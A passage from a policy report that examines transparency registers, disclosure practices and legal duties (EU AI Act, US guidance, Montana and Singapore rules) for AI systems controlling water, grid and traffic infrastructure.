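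A typical entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes the algorithm's purpose, benefits, data, supplier and start date, and how people supervise it. One entry, the regional water board's *Nitrous oxide emission reduction RWZI Amsterdam-West*, describes an AI agent at a sewage works in Amsterdam. Since July 2022, the agent has controlled aeration, the supply of air to the sewage, on one of the plant's seven treatment lines. Its purpose is to reduce emissions of nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. It uses sensor readings of oxygen, ammonium, nitrate and nitrous oxide, along with water and air flows.

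Residents can learn from this entry that the AI exists, what it is for and that staff can switch it off, but very little about its limits. The English translation reads "the algorithm is bounded by the business operators", but it gives no minimum oxygen level, maximum rate of change or description of what happens when the AI reaches a bound. The field for an impact assessment is empty.

The agent also relies on an algorithm that estimates how much water flows to each treatment line. That algorithm has its own entry, which states that it makes no decisions. This may be accurate, but a wrong estimate could still lead the agent to supply too much or too little air. A useful register would link such entries and show which systems depend on which.

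Register entries often have blank fields. In a March 2026 listing of 1,424 entries, seven of the ten most recently edited had a blank impact-assessment field. One of the seven was in the category for algorithms with a significant impact. Ten recent entries are not a representative sample. An organisation may also have done an assessment without recording it in the register, but residents would not be able to find it there.

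It is even harder to know how many systems are missing from the register. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) provides a rare independent count. Seventy central government organisations told the court that they were using or had used 433 AI systems, and only 5% of these, or about 22, were in the register. The court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. The register has grown since then, but this does not show what share of systems it now covers. The responsible ministry has asked the government's audit service to examine how consistently organisations complete their entries.

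No comparable audit of Helsinki's register appears to have been published. The best way to test whether either city's register is complete would be to compare it with purchasing records, software inventories and the AI systems that auditors find on site.

### Disclosure, security, privacy and trade secrets

Publishing every log entry would help attackers, but secrecy carries its own risk, because a utility can use it to hide repeated failures. Tiered access gives different people different parts of the record. For the water utility, it could work like this:

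| Information | Residents | Regulators and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Each limit in plain terms, its owner and the date of every breach | At once | At once |
| Tank depths | Lowest depth each day, after 90 days | Full readings at once |
| A pump that is out of service | After the repair | At once |
| Network diagrams and controller settings | Not released | On the utility's premises |
| Identity of the operator who approved a command | Job title only | A code, with the name available for an investigation |
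| The AI's internal workings | General description | Under a confidentiality agreement |

Delayed release works for information that is dangerous only for a time. A list of broken pumps, for example, is much less useful to an attacker after the repairs. Delay works badly for information that stays sensitive, such as the position of a valve that could cut off a hospital's water supply. It would also be wrong to delay information that residents need to act on, for example by boiling their water.

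These records raise privacy concerns for both customers and staff. Minute-by-minute flow at a station serving three homes could show when people are away, though at a station serving 400 it reveals little about any one home. For small stations, the utility could publish daily totals for several stations combined. Operators who worry that managers will use approval times to discipline them may delay approvals to look careful, which would make the log less informative. The utility should agree with staff beforehand on who may use these records and for what.

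A vendor has a reasonable claim to keep its model's design from competitors, but a much weaker claim to withhold the limits a public utility has set or the harm the service has caused. Waymo, for instance, could give San Francisco the location and duration of every stop without revealing how its cars' software works.

The Iberian investigation used similar compromises. The panel offered companies confidential treatment, then published its findings. Spain's government released a 182-page non-confidential version of its own report, according to WattClarity's *The Non-Confidential Report (182 pages) into the Iberian blackout* (2025). Arranging confidentiality during an investigation takes time, so a city should settle the terms beforehand. It should also require a written reason and a review date for each item it withholds, and let someone outside the utility overrule decisions to withhold.

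Chained hashes can make delayed release more trustworthy. The utility could publish its latest digest every day and the records themselves 90 days later. Anyone could then check that nobody had altered the records in the meantime. Removing a sensitive detail would normally break this check, because the digest depends on the whole record. To avoid this, the utility could hash each field separately and build the record's digest from the field digests. It could then replace any field it withholds with that field's digest.

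Short fields need extra protection. A depth between 0 and 25 feet, measured in tenths, has only 251 possible values, so an outsider could hash them all and see which one matched. Adding a long, secret random number to each field before hashing prevents this. When a field is no longer sensitive, the utility can release its value and random number, and anyone can confirm that they match the digest it published earlier.

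## What the law requires

A utility may log its AI coordinator's decisions and publish the system's limits as good practice. Whether anyone can require this depends on the country and on how the law classifies the AI. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* explains that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations on AI, whereas the European Union chose binding rules.

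The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to DATUREX's *Recital 55*, legislators included these systems because a failure could endanger lives on a large scale and disrupt ordinary social and economic life.

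### Which AI systems count as safety components

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. An AI system now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

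The provider, the company that develops or sells the AI, determines the AI's intended purpose, so a provider could describe a pump controller as an energy-saving tool. The failure test limits how much this helps the provider, because a controller that saves energy can still drain a tank if it fails.

The European Commission has drafted guidelines on how to apply these rules. The table gives some of the examples in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*.

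| Service | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the signals | Analyses traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Water | Works as a pressure sensor; predicts sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicts when pipelines need maintenance |
| Heating | No example | Robots that patrol a plant and only detect problems |
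| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasts demand; warns operators of likely outages |
| Digital infrastructure | Controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicts the load on a network |

The gas example is outside the high-risk class partly because existing safety systems keep working independently of the AI. The water utility in this report could make the same argument about its level switch. Strong physical limits could reduce a utility's legal duties, which is a reasonable incentive if the backup is independent. In the stuck-sensor example, the backup was not independent because the switch and the AI used the same sensor.

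The exclusion of outage warnings is harder to defend. The Commission reasons that a false warning does not cause an outage, but a missing warning can do harm, as it did when FirstEnergy's alarms failed in 2003.

Anomaly detection on electricity grids is high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions, but not when it only gives an operator something to check. The same control-room screen could do both. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the draft, human involvement does not change a system's classification. An approval gate would therefore not be enough to take an AI coordinator out of the high-risk class.

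The draft also dates from May 2026, before the EU adopted the new definition. It excludes AI forecasts of grid imbalances for lack of a "direct link" to harm, while accepting that a wrong forecast could affect grid stability. The new test based on failure does not contain the word "direct", so the Commission may need to reconsider this example. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised final guidelines by the end of 2026. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

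#### Operators and services outside the high-risk class

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft also requires that, for an AI system to count as high-risk, the organisation using it must be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate directive on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large city's water company but not at a small town's. An operator does not have to tell a vendor whether it has this status, and can instead use its purchasing documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules. A town whose utility falls outside the rules could do the same to get similar protection by contract.

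The list does not include food supply, as the Austrian regulator RTR's summary of the covered services confirms. An AI that runs greenhouses, cold stores or food deliveries is therefore not high-risk under this heading, though it could be under another, for example as a safety component in a regulated product.

The water pumps, cold stores and bus chargers share an electricity feeder, and any of the three AIs that control them could help overload it. However, the list includes water supply but not cold storage, and charging buses is not obviously part of managing road traffic.

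### What the high-risk duties are

The AI Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the AI. Four of them correspond closely to the limits described in earlier sections:

- Risk management. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, reduces them and tests the system against measures and thresholds chosen beforehand. This work continues throughout the system's life.
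- Logging. The system records events automatically. The provider and the deployer each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Human oversight. The provider designs the system so that people can understand its limitations, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The deployer assigns this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
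- Robustness. The system must cope adequately with errors, faults and attacks. Backup plans are one way to achieve this.

These duties do not set numerical limits. An assessor could ask how a provider tested its pump controller, but the Act does not specify a minimum tank depth. The fire authority and the utility's engineer would still have to set the 22-foot minimum.

Six months is also a short time to keep logs after a complicated failure. The panel on the Iberian blackout published its analysis of the causes almost 11 months after the event. A city should therefore require longer storage, or at least an automatic hold on deletion after an incident.

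The requirement to stop in a safe state addresses the harm that switching off an AI can cause. The Act also calls for measures that help people stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI, but in the experiments described earlier, warnings alone did not reliably make people catch the AI's errors.

Butt and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how a signal vendor, a city purchasing office and a maintenance contractor should divide oversight when they all help to run one system. The contract between them has to specify this.

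#### When a utility becomes the provider

If a utility buys a general office agent and connects it to the pumps, the utility changes the agent's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, and so becomes its provider under the Act. The utility then takes on the provider's heavier duties, even if it hasn't developed any AI.

The 2026 amendments require the original vendor to help in this situation by supplying technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. The vendor does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A utility should look for such a clause before connecting the agent, because otherwise it could have to prove the safety of software it cannot inspect.

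The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or tool for it must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers that release their tools under an open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model.

### When the duties begin

The European Union's duties for high-risk AI in infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 in a regulation that took effect six days before the original deadline. It said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

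The duties apply to systems already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. This exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards. But AI intended for public authorities has to comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design doesn't change.

A private utility could therefore install a pump controller in November 2027 and might never have to meet the high-risk requirements. That depends largely on what counts as a significant change. The chiller trials suggested that an AI may need retraining on new data every season. If authorities don't count this retraining as a significant change, the exemption could last as long as the software is in use.

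Every provider and deployer, whatever the risk class, already has a milder duty to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Since the 2026 amendments, they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge, so a utility could comply without testing whether its operators can take over from the AI.

National authorities will supervise most infrastructure AI. The amendments gave the EU's central AI Office sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except for the infrastructure uses on the high-risk list. If a company sold a grid agent based on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the agent. The two regulators would need to cooperate after a failure, since it might be unclear whether the model or its connection to the grid was at fault.

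### What residents cannot demand

The AI Act gives people some protections against other high-risk AI that it withholds for infrastructure. Butt and colleagues identify three:

- An explanation. People can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, but not if the AI is a safety component in infrastructure.
- A fundamental-rights assessment. Before first using most other listed high-risk AI, public bodies must assess whom it could harm and how. They do not have to do this for infrastructure AI.
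- Registration in the EU's database. Infrastructure AI goes on a national register instead, and the Act does not require countries to make that register public.

The 2026 amendments left these exclusions in place. They changed the rights assessment only by making its paperwork simpler.

Butt and colleagues say the exclusions arose because legislators expected the laws for each sector to provide equivalent safeguards already. This makes some sense, because an electricity company already has a regulator, and a second set of assessments could add cost without making the grid safer.

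They reply that sector laws protect something different. EU laws on electricity markets, critical entities and intelligent transport aim to keep services running, but none gives residents a right to learn how an automated system reached a decision about their service. A grid operator could meet every reliability rule while its AI repeatedly cut power to the same district, and residents would have no right under these laws to find out why.

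This reply is convincing about what the sector laws lack, but removing the exclusion would help less than it might seem. The right to an explanation covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a particular person. A pumping plan that lowers the water pressure in 30 homes may not count as a decision about any particular resident. Butt and colleagues also acknowledge that an explanation of one system would not show how it interacted with another.

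The rights assessment would probably be more useful, because it happens before the AI starts work and covers groups as well as individuals. It could show that a load-shedding plan puts most of the burden on one district while there is still time to change the plan. The exclusion does not stop a city from voluntarily doing and publishing such an assessment.

#### Whether other EU laws fill the gap

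Two cases from earlier sections show how much other laws cover. In the first, the pumping plan keeps water pressure low in 30 hilltop homes. In the second, which moves Butt and colleagues' Dubai scenario to an EU city, a driver contests a fine that the electricity company's AI and the traffic agency's AI helped cause.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest decisions that computers make about them without human involvement. It probably wouldn't help residents of the hilltop homes, because a pumping plan can be made without personal data. The driver has a better case, and recent rulings have strengthened it. In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that an explanation of an automated decision cannot consist of vague descriptions.

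Even so, Butt and colleagues see obstacles for the driver. The electricity company has no duty under this right to share its logs with the agency that issued the fine. And if an officer glanced at the fine before it went out, the agency could argue that the decision was not fully automated. The GDPR also requires impact assessments for risky uses of personal data, but each organisation assesses only its own uses.

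The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires operators of essential services to manage security risks and report serious incidents. These requirements could help prevent an attack on either AI, but they don't entitle the households or the driver to an explanation. Butt and colleagues add that the directive doesn't require operators to assess how their autonomous systems might affect another operator's.

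The directive on critical entities requires an operator's risk assessment to consider how its service and those in other sectors depend on each other. In July 2026 the Commission also published guidance for operators that covers cross-sector risks, according to CDE Almería, though it is not binding. These measures could lead an electricity company to notice that traffic signals depend on its feeder. But they concern disruption to services, so unfair effects on residents could still go unexamined.

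Liability law works only after harm has occurred. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI caused harm. Claimants can instead use the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective software and lets courts order them to disclose technical evidence.

That directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so neither low water pressure nor a fine would support a claim. If the driver had crashed at a junction where the signals had lost power, a claim might be possible, but the driver would have to show which of several systems was defective and that the defect caused the crash. That is difficult to show when three agencies run the systems under separate contracts.

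### Guidance and binding rules in the United States

The United States relies on a mix of voluntary guidance, older sector rules and state laws. The most specific guidance is a document that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025. It applies to more systems than the EU's high-risk rules, because it covers advisory tools and efficiency software as well as safety components. It also covers food companies, since the US government counts food and agriculture as critical infrastructure.

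CISA advises caution about AI that directly influences equipment, which would lead most operators to keep a person involved in its decisions. It also advises logging inputs and outputs with timestamps, which is more specific than the EU's general duty to record events. Finally, it calls for failsafe mechanisms and for operators to include AI in their incident response plans.

This advice is not binding by itself. A regulator could write it into a permit, or a city could write it into a contract, but either would then have to choose the threshold at which the fallback takes over. CISA also acknowledges that a reliable audit trail of AI decisions may be hard to produce even where regulations require one.

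After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards mandatory for grid operators, and since 2007 companies that break them have risked fines that can exceed $1 million a day. The standards cover matters such as operator training, emergency plans and cybersecurity. They apply to the company whether a person or a program makes the decision, though they are not specific to AI.

These standards also contain a rare binding rule about how one service affects another. Plans for manual load shedding must limit power cuts at important gas facilities, because some power stations need the gas. A similar rule could protect water pumps or traffic signals. But the standards cover the high-voltage grid, not local distribution, where a city's AI coordinator would probably do most of its work with pumps and chargers.

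NIST has a general framework for managing AI risks and a guide to operational technology, both of which are voluntary. The framework can gain legal force when a law refers to it, as happened in Montana. In January 2026, NIST also asked for public comments on the security of AI agents, according to Butt and colleagues.

### Montana's law on AI-controlled infrastructure

Montana has a rare law written specifically for infrastructure under AI control. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), anyone who uses a "critical" AI system to control all or part of a critical infrastructure facility must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or another recognised one. The governor signed the act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), and it took effect immediately.

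Montana legislators removed several requirements from the original bill before passing it. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the bill had required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. An earlier text, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025), also required them to test a fallback every year and to consider what a shutdown might disrupt.

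| Question | Earlier bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Must people be able to take control from the AI? | Yes, within a reasonable time | No such duty |
| Must there be a fallback? | Yes, as part of the policy | No such duty |
| How often must the operator review the policy? | Every year, with tests | No set interval |
| When must the policy exist? | No deadline in the wording on annual reviews | After deployment, with no deadline |

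Under the enacted law, the operator develops its policy "after deploying the system", so an AI could control a water supply for months before anyone wrote down its risks. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, and the law does not explicitly require that plan to address AI.

Which systems the law covers is also unclear. An AI is critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the law does not define that term. Colorado's 2024 AI law used it for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a Montana court read it that way, the duty might not apply to a pump controller. The law also exempts AI that performs a narrow procedural task, and language-based assistants that make recommendations under a policy against unlawful content. It contains no penalty for operators that fail to write the required policy.

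The law's other main provision could make local limits harder to impose. If a state, city or county restriction on the private use of computing infringes rights to property or free expression, it must be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The law lists risk management policies for AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest, but it does not mention shutdown powers. A city that required a private utility to install a stop control might therefore have to defend the rule in court. It would have more freedom with a utility it owned, because it could set the limits as the operator.

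### Guidance for agents in Singapore

In January 2026, Singapore issued a governance framework for AI agents, which Butt and colleagues describe as the first national attempt at guidance specifically for agents. It addresses organisations that deploy agents and does not cover a street where three agencies each run AI systems that affect the others. A water utility could use such a framework to govern its own agents, but would still need an agreement with the grid operator about the combined effects of their systems.

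### Which rules bind and whether they cover interactions

| Instrument | Whom it binds | From when | Does it cover interactions between systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties for infrastructure | Providers and deployers of safety components | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2030 for older, unchanged systems intended for public authorities | No, it treats each system separately |
| EU draft guidelines on high-risk AI | No one | Final version promised by the end of 2026 | No, they classify individual systems |
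| GDPR | Organisations that control the use of personal data | May 2018 | No, each organisation answers for its own decisions |
| NIS2 | Operators of essential and other important services | October 2024, through national laws | Not between different operators' AI systems |
| EU directive on critical entities | Operators that governments designate | After designation | Partly, through dependencies between sectors |
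| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Only in court, after harm |
| CISA's joint guidance | No one | December 2025 | Mainly covers one operator's systems |
| US grid reliability standards | Owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid | June 2007 | Partly, between grid operators and with gas facilities |
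| NIST's AI risk framework | No one, unless a law or contract requires it | January 2023 | No, it assumes one bounded system |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Users of critical AI at critical infrastructure facilities | April 2025 | No |
| Singapore's framework for agents | No one | January 2026 | Not between separate public agencies |
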